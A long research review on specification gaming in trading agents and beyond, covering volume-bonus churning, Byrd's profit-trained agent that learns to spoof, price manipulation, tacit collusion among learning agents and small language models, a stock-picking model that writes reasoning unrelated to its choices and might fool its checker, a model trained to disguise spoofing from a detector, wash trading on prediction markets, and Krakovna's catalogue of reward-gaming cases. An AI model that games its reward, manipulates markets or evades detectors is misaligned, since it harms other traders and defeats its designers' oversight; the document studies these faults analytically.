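In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) may have found the same behaviour in a much simpler simulation with random prices. Their market maker set its own buying and selling prices. When they trained it on profit alone, it repeatedly scored exactly zero. They conjecture that it learned to set prices that nobody would accept, which would fit its generally wider spreads.

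Penalising Nand and Guney's agent for large holdings and low cash led to narrower spreads and higher profits, whereas the holding penalty in the Amazon simulator reduced trading. The results may differ because Nand and Guney's penalty applied only above a threshold, so an agent could hold a moderate number of shares without being penalised.

Some of the rational agents trained by Aldridge and colleagues also stopped trading. The REINFORCE agents for AAVE and SUI settled at zero exposure, with no returns and no volatility. The researchers call this a degenerate solution under a strong volatility penalty. But the DQN agent for AAVE had the same reward and did trade, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Either zero exposure was the best policy and DQN failed to find it, or REINFORCE got stuck at a worse policy. The second is plausible, because an agent that almost never invests gets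 almost only zero rewards, which give it little to learn from. We can't tell which happened without the agents' total scores.

This affects whether inactivity counts as specification gaming. It does if doing nothing earns the best available score and the designer wanted a working market maker. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists two such cases, a Go program that learned to pass forever and a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. An agent that gets stuck at zero when a better policy exists has only failed to learn. If the designer cared only about profit and no profitable trade was available, not trading was the right choice.

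### Why designers reward volume

Early work on market making focused more on risk than on volume. Chan and Shelton first applied reinforcement learning to market making in 2001, according to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024). Since then, the usual aim has been to make a profit while limiting the risk that prices move against the shares the agent holds. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the "natural" reward, profit and loss at each step, often made learning unstable and did not give the best results. Reducing the reward for some gains worked better in that study, and Mohl and colleagues later used a reward of this kind.

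Designers have also tried to encourage round trips that earn the spread. The reward in *Integrating Tick-level Data and Periodical Signal for High-frequency Market Making* (2023) penalises large holdings to discourage the agent from waiting for prices to move. Like churning, these round trips leave the agent's holding unchanged, but they require customers who accept the agent's prices.

One reason to add a volume term to a trading agent's reward is to keep the agent in the market and available to customers. *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (2021) describes agents whose reward combines profit with how close they come to a target market share. Changing the weight between the two produces behaviour ranging from trading only for profit to trading mainly for a larger market share. Because the target is a particular share, trading beyond it does not increase the market-share part of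 the reward.

A payment per share could also get an agent that has stopped trading to start again, as long as the payment is not too large. Suppose a market maker loses an average of $0.005 a share when it serves customers, and $0.03 a share when it churns by buying and selling at other people's prices. A bonus of $0.01 a share makes serving customers profitable but leaves churning unprofitable. A bonus of $0.05 makes both profitable, and the agent can churn without waiting for a customer.

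The other reason is that trading volume is worth money to market makers and exchanges. Exchanges pay market makers to trade, and for many firms these payments are a primary source of revenue, according to *IMM* (2023). That paper adds a bonus for transactions to a market maker's reward. *Market making and incentives design in the presence of a dark pool* (2019) takes the exchange's side and works out a payment that would lead a market maker to attract more transactions.

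*Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design* (2022) gives a formula that shows where the stated reward can part from the firm's interests:

reward = trading profits + λ × (incentive × units of liquidity provided)

The incentive is what the exchange pays for each unit the market maker supplies to other traders, and λ (unrelated to the crash penalty above) is the weight of that payment in the agent's reward. When λ is 1, the reward equals the firm's actual income. If the exchange pays $0.002 a share, the agent will accept a trading loss of up to $0.002 a share to collect it, and the firm loses nothing overall. If the designer sets λ to 3 to encourage more trading, the agent will accept a loss of up to $0.006 a share for the same payment. At that limit, the agent's reward breaks even but the firm loses $0.004 a share.

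## What do trading agents do when the reward is profit?

A designer who wants to prevent churning could drop the volume bonus and reward profit alone. Every pointless round trip then lowers the score, and the stated reward matches what the firm earns. But a profit figure does not show whether the trades were legal, whether the agent competed with other traders or held back from competing, or whether it was lucky.

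### Spoofing

A spoofer places orders to mislead other traders and then cancels them. Suppose a trader who owns a stock posts large orders to buy more of it, just below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Under US law, traders are spoofing if they place an order that they already mean to withdraw before anyone trades against it.

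In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether an agent rewarded for profit would learn to spoof. The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders, who bought and sold according to private estimates of the stock's value, and ten fast traders. A spoofer could fool only the fast traders, because they predicted short-term price moves from the list of waiting orders.

The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Its reward was the gain or loss whenever it sold its shares, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. One version could only buy at the current price, sell or do nothing. It could not spoof because it could not cancel orders, and it made about $405 a day. Another version could also post offers to buy slightly below the current price, cancel them and replace them. It made $61,764 a day with offers of 2,500 shares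 and $120,997 a day with offers of 1,500.

To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network on 2.6 million short sequences of actions, about 3% of them from a hand-written spoofing program. The network scores a sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The profit-seeking agent averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed spoofing rule and 0 for a fixed honest one.

The fast traders lost much more than the agent gained. With offers of 2,500 shares, nine of the ten fast traders lost about $757,000 each on an average day. The agent kept less than 1% of what the fast traders lost, and nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders.

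The reward had no term for spoofing, but Byrd predicted that the agent would spoof, and had already checked that a spoofing rule built from the same actions made money. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for profit is enough to produce spoofing when the agent can post and cancel orders, but not how often this happens in practice.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, says that reckless trading does not count as spoofing, and Byrd suggests that a learning agent's inadvertent spoofing might not be a violation either. A designer who wants to keep an agent from spoofing may therefore need a stricter standard than the law.

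### What the spoofing penalty cost

Byrd then used the spoofing score to reduce the reward for each profitable sale:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

A sale that makes $1,000 counts as $1,000 if the score is 0 and as $245 if the score is 0.755. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change the best policy. A separate version left the reward unchanged and made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

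With the reduced reward, the agent made $19,987 a day and its average spoofing score fell to 0.072. The other version made $21,871 with a score of 0.043. Avoiding detectable spoofing therefore cost about two-thirds of the $61,764 profit. It also removed some rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when other traders accepted the fake offers.

It is less clear that the agents had stopped manipulating the market. They still earned about forty times as much as the honest agents, and most of the fast traders still lost about $85,000 a day each, compared with about $1,700 when the agent was honest. An innocent explanation is that posting offers let the agents buy more cheaply. But they may also have used those offers to move the price in ways that the detector missed, since it used only the type and direction of each action, not its price or size. Byrd acknowledges that the method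 can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

A model can also learn to avoid a detector. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned to spoof a simulated market and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary market making. The researchers wanted the model to evade detection and trained a detector against it.

### Moving the price without fake orders

An agent can also profit by moving the price with real trades alone. Tsaknaki and colleagues define price manipulation as a round trip that makes money on average purely because of the trader's own price impact. Under this technical definition, manipulation doesn't require deception.

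In the simulated market, a trade's permanent effect on the price is proportional to the trade's size raised to the power 0.1, so buying a tenth of a share moves the price 79% as far as buying a whole share. A trader can therefore push the price up cheaply with many tiny purchases, then sell everything at the higher price.

The agent could trade for 21 steps and had to end with no shares. It used an algorithm called DDPG, in which one neural network chooses the size of each trade and another estimates the future reward. After 500 practice rounds, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last.

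Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that started with the correct formula for price impact but estimated the coefficients from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. The table gives each method's average final cash, based on 1,000 new simulations of each trained or estimated strategy.

| Volatility | DDPG, 500 rounds | Formula, 500 orders | Formula, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
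| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

When both had the same amount of data, DDPG did better than the formula, because errors in the estimated coefficients led to costly strategies. With ten times the data, the formula did better than DDPG at the lowest volatility. DDPG's profits were statistically significant at the two lower volatilities but not at the highest, which the researchers based on real Microsoft share prices. At that volatility, even strategies calculated from the true coefficients made no significant profit in the tests.

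The reward is also a problem, because the paper's formula multiplies the price by the number of shares bought and subtracts the temporary impact cost. Buying therefore raises the reward, even though it uses up cash. This doesn't appear to be a misprint, since the researchers derive from the formula that buying maximises the reward at each step, and they report that reversing the sign makes the agent sell first. The agent may have learned to buy because buying was rewarded, and then sold because it had to end with no shares. The strategy did make money in the calmer markets, but this reward makes the experiment weaker evidence that an agent seeking profit would discover it.

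### Traders that hold back

Agents can also make money by not competing with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several learning agents had better information than other traders about what an asset was worth. The agents could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate, but they earned more than they would have if they had competed.

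The study is based on the Kyle model, a standard description of trading on private information. Informed traders place orders, other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. Large informed orders move the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit on each share.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate orders and profits for two informed traders. If they compete, each orders 0.71 units for every unit of the asset's hidden value. Their joint profit is highest if each orders only 0.53, which earns them 12.5% more than competing. But the paper's formula also implies that if one trader keeps to 0.53, the other does best to order about 0.80. The trader who orders more then earns about 27% more than under competition, and the other earns about 16% less.

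Dou and colleagues found two ways their agents came to hold back anyway. One is a price-trigger strategy. According to *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025), the agents traded cautiously until a large price swing set off aggressive trading. The threat of this response can make cheating unprofitable. The strategy appeared when there was little random trading, which makes sense because a swing is then more likely to mean that somebody cheated. It also required many investors who do not respond to information about the asset's value.

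In other conditions, the agents held back because of a fault in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. A large order can lose money through bad luck even if such orders are profitable on average. A Q-learning agent then lowers its estimate of that action's value and may stop trying it, so the estimate never recovers. A lucky result has a less lasting effect, because the agent keeps trying the action and corrects its estimate.

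High profits alone cannot show which of these is happening. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) describes the economist Joseph Harrington's account of collusion, in which traders reward cooperation and penalise departures from it. To test for such penalties, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared the other agent's response with its behaviour in the original.

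Tran and Yu first tested Q-learning traders. These had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to what a cartel would do, but a trader that cheated met no response and gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. They attribute this to over-pruning. When they also updated the agents' estimates for actions they had not taken, the bias disappeared. With much less random trading, the agents did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

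Tran and Yu also trained small language models by having them trade against copies of themselves. One with 0.6 billion parameters learned to order exactly the value shown in its prompt. In a market with a lot of random trading, it earned 15% more than under competition, slightly more than a cartel would earn in theory. But it never responded to cheating, and it placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader, so the extra profit came from a fixed rule that happened to suit that market rather than from collusion. In a market with half as much random trading, the same rule would mean trading more aggressively than under competition.

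The researchers also found no punishment among language models that traded without special training or instructions. Punishment did appear in another game, in which two firms set prices for customers. A model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Another, trained against a rival that copied its last price, learned to keep its price high but did not respond to cuts. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a 10% price cut lost money against the first model and made money against the second.

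Even the first result was fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced a pair that made a 10% cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The trained models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models might learn other strategies.

### Is collusion specification gaming?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Brown has a point about the ordinary meaning of "collude", since Dou and colleagues themselves say that their agents had no agreement, communication or intent. But specification gaming does not require intent, so the agents' behaviour could still count as specification gaming even if "collusion" is the wrong word.

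Whether a price-trigger strategy counts as specification gaming depends on whose specification it is. A firm that wanted its agent to make as much money as possible has nothing to fix, because each agent is playing a repeated game well. The strategy is much closer to specification gaming for a regulator who wrote the market's rules to encourage competition, since the market follows those rules without being competitive. In that case the flaw is in the regulator's rules, and changing one firm's reward may do little because other firms still profit from holding back.

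In over-pruning, by contrast, each agent fails to maximise even its own reward. It could earn more by trading more aggressively, and the high profits depend on the other agents making the same mistake. Over-pruning is therefore better described as a learning failure with a harmful side effect. A better learning algorithm could remove it but might make price-trigger strategies easier to learn. According to Rogelberg, regulators usually look for messages between traders. That approach would not detect either behaviour.

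### Rewarding luck

In a simulated market, a designer can run the same day thousands of times to average out luck, but real market history happened only once. If a stock doubled in price during the training period, every answer that picked it earns a high reward, even if there was no good reason to buy it. Stocks with large price swings produce the largest lucky gains, so a model that memorises past winners may end up choosing gambles.

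*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found signs of specification gaming in a language model with 8 billion parameters that read daily financial news and picked stocks. The reward was how much the chosen stocks beat a market index over the next ten days, after trading costs. For each prompt, training compared eight answers and made those with above-average rewards more likely. After training on returns alone, the model made more money on later Chinese market data than it had before training, but its explanations often had little to do with the news it had read.

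The researchers added a check on the reasoning. A program finds the passages in the news that mention the chosen stocks, and a second language model scores three things: whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the reasoning supports the choice, and whether the passages support the choice directly. The average is a score s between 0 and 1. One version of the reward adds 2s to the return r. The other multiplies them:

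reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

A 10-point gain counts as 15 with perfect reasoning and as 5 with the worst. A 10-point loss counts as a loss of 10 with perfect reasoning and of 20 with the worst. Losses need a separate rule because multiplying the return by the reasoning score would make a loss smaller when the reasoning was worse. When Sun and colleagues tried this simpler formula, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable choices but 0.578 on losing ones. They interpret the lower score as the model evading the penalty. However, the model could not see the return when it wrote its reasoning, so worse reasoning may also have led to worse choices.

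The trained models learned from Chinese data up to June 2025. The table shows their results for July to October 2025.

| Training reward | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| Return plus 2s | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% |
| Return multiplied as above | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% |

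The check restored the link between the model's reasons and its choices, but this is less impressive because the researchers evaluated the model with the same kind of reasoning score they had trained it to raise. The multiplied reward barely changed the return in China. In the US it did better than training on returns alone, but results varied by about four percentage points between training runs, and the untrained model earned more than any of the trained ones. Four months is also a short time to separate skill from luck. Sun and colleagues say longer training might teach the model to fool the checker.

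### When the reward is right and the agent still fails

An agent can perform badly even when its reward is correct. Wong and Campajola used a market game whose best strategy is known. In the game, a broker takes orders from one trader with private information and from other clients whose orders are random, then trades in the open market to manage the shares it has taken on. They checked that the rewards from each step added up to the broker's intended payoff, apart from unpredictable price changes that average zero.

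They trained the broker with PPO, a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agent came close to the best strategy when there were no random client orders, but with them its average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the best strategy. Both figures use the same reward, so this was poor performance rather than specification gaming.

Further tests suggested that the problem lay in the learning process. When Wong and Campajola showed the same kind of network the correct actions, it learned to imitate them well, although they ran this test only in the easier market, without random client orders. In the harder market, the agent had severe trouble ranking similar actions. Its estimates picked the better one in 51.7% of 120 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Wong and Campajola also multiplied every reward by 100, which lowered the payoff in all five training runs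 even though it leaves the best strategy unchanged.

Comparing an agent's score with another strategy's under the stated reward therefore helps diagnose a bad result. Byrd's spoofing agent earned far more than the honest rule under its own reward, so its learning had worked and the reward was missing something. The broker scored far below a strategy that was available to it, so rewriting the reward would have been the wrong fix.

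Most designers do not know the best possible strategy, but they can still identify a learning failure if any simple rule scores higher than the agent under the same reward. Failing to find such a rule is much weaker evidence that the agent learned well, because a better strategy may exist that nobody has tried.

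## What happens in real markets that pay for volume?

Exchanges earn fees on trades, and a busy exchange attracts more customers, so many exchanges reward traders for volume. Spatt's *Is Equity Market Exchange Structure Anti-Competitive?* describes how the three major groups of US stock exchanges give discounts to firms that trade more. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance still counted volume towards its VIP levels in July 2026. Kalshi is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event happens. In October 2024 it relaunched a programme that pays back a percentage of each trader's weekly volume, which it describes in *What is the Volume Incentive Program?*. In these schemes the exchange acts as the designer, and its customers and their software act as the agent.

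### The regulator's warning

On 12 August 2026, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sent prediction markets an advisory on incentive programmes, Letter No. 26-23. *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’* (O'Boyle, 2026) quotes the staff's warning that volume rewards with "steep tiers or threshold bonuses" can encourage people to "trade solely to reach volume targets". The staff listed wash trading and pre-arranged trading among the risks. Their warning was about how programmes are designed, and was not a finding that particular traders had exploited one.

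A volume threshold can make empty trades profitable if reaching it raises the rate on the whole week's volume. Suppose an exchange pays 1 cent a contract, or 2 cents to anyone who trades 100,000 contracts in a week, and a trader has reached 90,000. If the higher rate covers only contracts beyond the threshold, the next 10,000 earn 1 cent each. If it covers the whole week's volume, the payment jumps from $900 to $2,000, so those 10,000 contracts earn 11 cents each. Empty trades that cost 5 cents a contract would be profitable only under the second rule. Kalshi's tiers avoid the jump because each rate applies only to the volume within its tier, as with tax brackets.

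CFTC staff expect each exchange to work out what behaviour its incentives might encourage and watch for it, including trading patterns that exploit thresholds and rebates, according to Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*. The staff recommend automatic alerts in real time, though an exchange may show that another method works. They also object to unlimited rebates, and to payments that guarantee market makers a profit or cover their losses. Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, quotes the advisory as saying it "does not create new obligations", but the staff recommended that exchanges review their existing programmes and file any amendments by 14 September.

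Some programmes already have limits of this kind. Gemini caps its rewards for prediction-market trading at $1.5 million in total and $250,000 per participant, and counts only "bona fide executed trades". The caps are easy to enforce, but deciding which trades are bona fide is much harder, even with a complete record of trades.

### Finding wash trades on Polymarket

Polymarket, another prediction market, settles its trades on a public blockchain. Anyone can see which accounts, called wallets, traded with each other, but not who owns them. One person can open thousands of wallets. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used these records to estimate how much of Polymarket's volume was wash trading.

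They started with how often wallets close their positions, since a wash trader wants its money back quickly to trade again. Each wallet's initial score is the share of its volume in markets where it had at least once sold off, or otherwise cancelled out, 99.5% or more of its largest holding. Market makers also close positions all the time, so the researchers then adjusted the scores according to whom each wallet traded with:

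new score = ½ × initial score + ½ × average score of trading partners

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. The researchers repeated this step until the scores settled. They then flagged a trade if both wallets scored above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off, always at least 0.8, separately for each market so that flagged wallets traded as little as possible with everyone else.

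A market maker that always closes its positions starts with a score of 1, and customers who never close theirs start at 0. If the customers trade only with the market maker, its score settles at ⅔ and theirs at ⅓, both too low to be flagged. In a closed ring of wallets that all start at 1, every score stays at 1. The method can therefore distinguish the market maker from the wallets in the ring even if they have the same turnover.

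One ring in the data has 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY". Two of them passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour at an unchanged price, until an outsider's order intercepted one of the trades. Together, the 200 wallets traded more than 116 million shares and lost $57.86.

Other traders took advantage of how Polymarket displays volume. The site puts a dollar sign in front of the number of shares traded, whatever they cost. A wallet called monasa sold about 12,000 shares and bought them back 280 times in a few hours, for a total of 6.7 million shares traded. The price was $0.002 or less, so the 12,000 shares were worth no more than about $24.

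### How much of the volume was empty

Sirolly and colleagues classify nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 as likely wash trading, and flag 14% of its wallets. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, likely wash trading made up 45% of volume in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets.

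The researchers stress that these are estimates, because there is no "ground truth" about which trades were wash trades. The November version had not been peer reviewed, according to *Polymarket volume inflated by 'artificial' activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025). The method also makes visible mistakes. With the researchers' preferred settings, it does not flag monasa's trades, although monasa's 1,811 partners all opened their wallets within the same 18 minutes. But money transfers between wallets and shared patterns in wallet names, which the method does not use, support many of the large clusters it found.

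Other estimates vary widely. The research firm Chaos Labs put wash trading at around a third of volume in the 2024 presidential market (Fortune, 2024). *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a median of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. Both figures are lower bounds because they count only trades that a wallet makes with itself or immediately reverses with the same partner. Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023.

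A third approach is to look for closed loops, in which shares pass through several wallets and return to the first. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) uses loops of up to five steps and cautions that nobody has checked the measure against confirmed wash trades. When Sirolly and colleagues tried an earlier loop-finding method on their data, it missed much of the volume that their own method flagged. Loops break whenever an outsider intercepts a trade, and a careful wash trader can avoid forming them. The low estimates are therefore weak evidence that wash trading was rare, but the 25% estimate assumes that wallets which mostly trade with each other have a common owner or an arrangement.

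### Why anyone would bother

Polymarket was not openly paying these wallets for volume, but Sirolly and colleagues think many of the traders were hoping for an airdrop, a free distribution of a new cryptocurrency to past users, often in proportion to their activity. Rumours of one had circulated for more than a year when Polymarket confirmed it in October 2025. Sirolly told Beyoud that peaks in wash trading were more likely to coincide with rumours about the token, while genuine volume rose with news about the events themselves. Traders may also have wanted to draw attention to a market, since Polymarket's home page ranks markets by volume over the past day. The researchers do not suggest that Polymarket was responsible for the wash trading.

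The airdrop explanation fits the earlier break-even condition that churning is profitable when the bonus per share exceeds the cost. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the study, and a trader who owns both wallets pays the spread to himself, so he loses money on trades only when an outsider occasionally intercepts one. The MAY wallets lost a total of about 50 cents per million shares. Even a small chance of a small reward could cover that loss, though the figure excludes the trader's time and the cost of using the blockchain.

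### When trading became free

Binance removed its fees on 13 bitcoin trading pairs on 8 July 2022. Within hours, volume in the bitcoin–tether pair reached 320,000 bitcoin, more than on any full day since March 2020, according to CoinDesk's *Binance Volume Surges After Zero Trading Fee Policy Goes Live* (2022). Traders had reportedly been using the free volume to earn VIP status, which brings lower fees on other trades. Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, promised changes to "remove all incentives to wash trade".

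Suppose, with invented figures, that VIP status would save a trader $5,000 a month and requires another $100 million of volume. With a fee of 0.1% and a half-spread of 0.002%, the extra trades cost $102,000, so nobody would make them for the status alone. Without the fee they cost $2,000, and the trader comes out $3,000 ahead. An exchange that cuts its fees can therefore make an old volume reward exploitable, even if the reward itself stays the same.

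Free trading also attracts genuine customers, so the surge doesn't show how much of the volume was empty. Kaiko's *Binance Volume Plummets After End of Zero-Fee Trading* (2023) reports that volume fell sharply after Binance ended the offer on 22 March 2023. The drop doesn't reveal the empty share either, because both wash traders and ordinary customers had reason to leave.

In August 2018, FCoin, another cryptocurrency exchange, added a 10% bonus to its reimbursement of trading fees after rivals began to reimburse more than 100%. Its volume rose by nearly 7,000% to over $2 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *How some cryptocurrency exchanges incentivize wash trading*. A trader who pays $100 in fees and gets $110 back profits from any round trip that loses less than $10 to the spread and price impact, provided the reimbursement keeps its value until the trader can sell it. By contrast, dYdX's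 *Trading Rewards* lists "Self-trading should not be profitable" as a design goal.

### Software agents with one customer

SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce* describes a network on which software agents can buy and sell services. In 2026, Virtuals Protocol, which runs the network, began paying the agents' builders from an incentive pool tied to the agents' revenue. Owners can still game a reward for sales instead of trades by sending an agent money from a second wallet and recording it as a sale.

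degenpepe7, in *Add wash trading detection*, a public complaint on GitHub, claims that this was widespread. The complaint divides each agent's number of distinct buyers by its number of transactions, and treats a ratio below 0.1 as suspicious and one below 0.03 as wash trading. About 90% of some 657 active agents fell into those two groups. Some of the agents with the highest revenue had thousands of transactions but only one or two buyers.

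Nobody seems to have independently confirmed the 90% figure, and degenpepe7 has an interest in the matter because they run a separate dashboard for tracking agents. The ratio is also a crude test. An agent with ten loyal customers who each buy 50 times scores 0.02 and counts as a wash trader, and any agent's ratio falls as its customers come back. Thousands of sales to one or two buyers are more suspicious, although a single large client could produce the same pattern.

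The operator's actions give the complaint some support. Some participants tried to manipulate the system during the first round of payments, and Virtuals introduced an "Agent Score" to combat spam and farming, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI with $1M* (2026). After the second round, in which 3,421 agents took part, Virtuals announced that the score would favour revenue from a diverse set of buyers and restrict concentrated spending, the same outlet reported in *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). That rule addresses the pattern in the complaint but does not show how common the pattern was. An owner could also respond to the rule by opening more wallets.

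The size of the pool mattered too. The first round paid builders about half a million dollars on just over $1 million of revenue, or nearly 50 cents per dollar (the article's headline gives the payout as $1 million). The second paid about $200,000 on $2.8 million, or 7 cents per dollar. If moving a dollar through one's own agent cost 10 cents (an invented figure), fake sales would be very profitable at the first rate and would lose money at the second. But these rates are averages, and a highly ranked agent may have received far more.

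Telling real sales from fake ones is harder here than on Polymarket. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), a study of x402, another payment system for software agents, points out that genuine customers are also automated and trade often. A platform that funds all its users' agents from one account looks just like a wash trader funding many wallets. Payments at fixed intervals may expose a simple script, since real demand varies, but a script can easily add random delays.

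No published evidence shows that any Virtuals agent chose to buy from itself. The simpler explanation is that owners set up the purchases. If so, the owners were gaming the operator's rules, using agents that worked as they intended.

### From people to learning agents

These cases support the claim that a volume reward larger than the cost of trading is enough to make a person, a script or a learned policy place empty trades. FCoin and Binance show the timing most clearly, because volume jumped when the terms changed, and Polymarket provides the clearest examples of the trades themselves. But a public offer reaches thousands of people, and only a few of them need to look for a loophole for empty trades to appear.

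A learning agent may never discover the strategy behind the MAY trades, which required several wallets, matching orders placed seconds apart and, if the airdrop explanation is right, a guess about a reward that nobody had yet announced. An agent with a single account cannot trade with itself on an exchange that blocks such trades, however long it trains. It can still churn by trading with others at their prices, which takes no planning but costs more, so a bonus that attracts wash traders may be too small to make that agent churn. US law prohibits wash trading, which presumably deters some people, but it does not deter an agent if the penalty appears nowhere in its reward or training data.

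## What does the general catalogue of cases contain?

Researchers in games, robotics and simulated evolution have recorded many cases that resemble churning and many that involve quite different faults. The best-known collection is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna began in 2018.

### How the list came together

Krakovna began by merging other people's lists. Her announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* reproduces in part, links to lists by Alex Irpan and the writer Gwern Branwen, and to a research paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. For the paper, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on mailing lists for stories about computer programs that evolve. They received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. In the 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples*, 14 of the 62 entries trace back to the paper and ten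 credit Branwen, some jointly with others.

Anyone can submit a case through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition or is merely a surprising solution. The list had 30 examples at its launch and later gained 20 more through the form. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. The 2024 copy is barely larger, and its newest case dates from 2021, so either contributions had almost stopped by 2024 or somebody made the copy from an older version. That copy has far fewer than the "hundreds of examples" reported in Longterm Wiki's summary.

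Some entries are borderline cases. In one, researchers had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm found a way to hit a box that forced the gripper open. Whether that was a hack depends on what the researchers wanted, as with AlphaGo's move 37.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

About 25 of the 62 entries come from evolutionary algorithms or simulated life, not reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and copies the better ones with random changes. The scoring rule is called the fitness function, and it serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher trying to evolve a walking robot might score each candidate on how far it walks before it falls.

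Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both search for whatever scores well, so the basic problem is much the same for both. But an evolutionary algorithm can often redesign a creature's body as well as its behaviour, while a reinforcement learning agent can usually change only its behaviour. A few entries involve neither method, such as PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games by trying out sequences of button presses in advance.

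The table sorts the main cases in this section by what the system exploited.

| What the system exploited | Reinforcement learning | Evolution | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small reward it could repeat | CoastRunners, Elevator Action, pinball | Q*bert | |
| A measurement standing in for the goal | Lego block, pancake | Tall creatures, jumping creatures | |
| The option of not playing | Road Runner, Go, Tennis | | Tetris |
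| A fault in the simulator | Spinning cheetah | Clapping creatures, aircraft landing | |
| A judge it could fool | Robot hand, Atari reward models | Organisms that played dead | |
| Access to the check itself | | Program repair | Eurisko |

### Small rewards that repeat

The best-known case similar to the churning agent is the boat in CoastRunners, a racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Its reinforcement learning agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it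 scored about 20% higher than human players did on average, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues call the target points a shaping reward. But according to OpenAI, the points were already the game's scoring system, so nobody added them to help the agent learn. A designer can therefore introduce this kind of fault by adopting a convenient existing measure, as a trading firm might adopt volume because its exchange already reports it.

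Whether a loop beats finishing depends on how long the agent has. Suppose a race is worth P points once and a loop is worth r points every k seconds. The loop scores more after

k·P/r seconds

If the race were worth 5,000 points and each ten-second loop 100 points, an agent would have to circle for 500 seconds to earn as much as it would from racing. It would therefore score more by racing if it had five minutes to play, and by circling if it had half an hour.

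*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that most of the recent work on Atari games stopped each game after 30 minutes, while an earlier set of guidelines used five. The paper argues for removing the limit and ending a game only after five minutes without any reward. This rule would stop an agent that is stuck, but it would never stop the boat, because the boat keeps earning reward.

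The catalogue's entry on Elevator Action comes from the same study. The agent learned to stay on the first floor and kill the first enemy over and over for a small reward. This is a weaker example than the boat because the entry doesn't indicate that the loop scored more than playing properly, and the game has no registered human record to compare the agent's score with. If ordinary play would have earned more, the agent had settled on a mediocre policy, and its learning was partly at fault.

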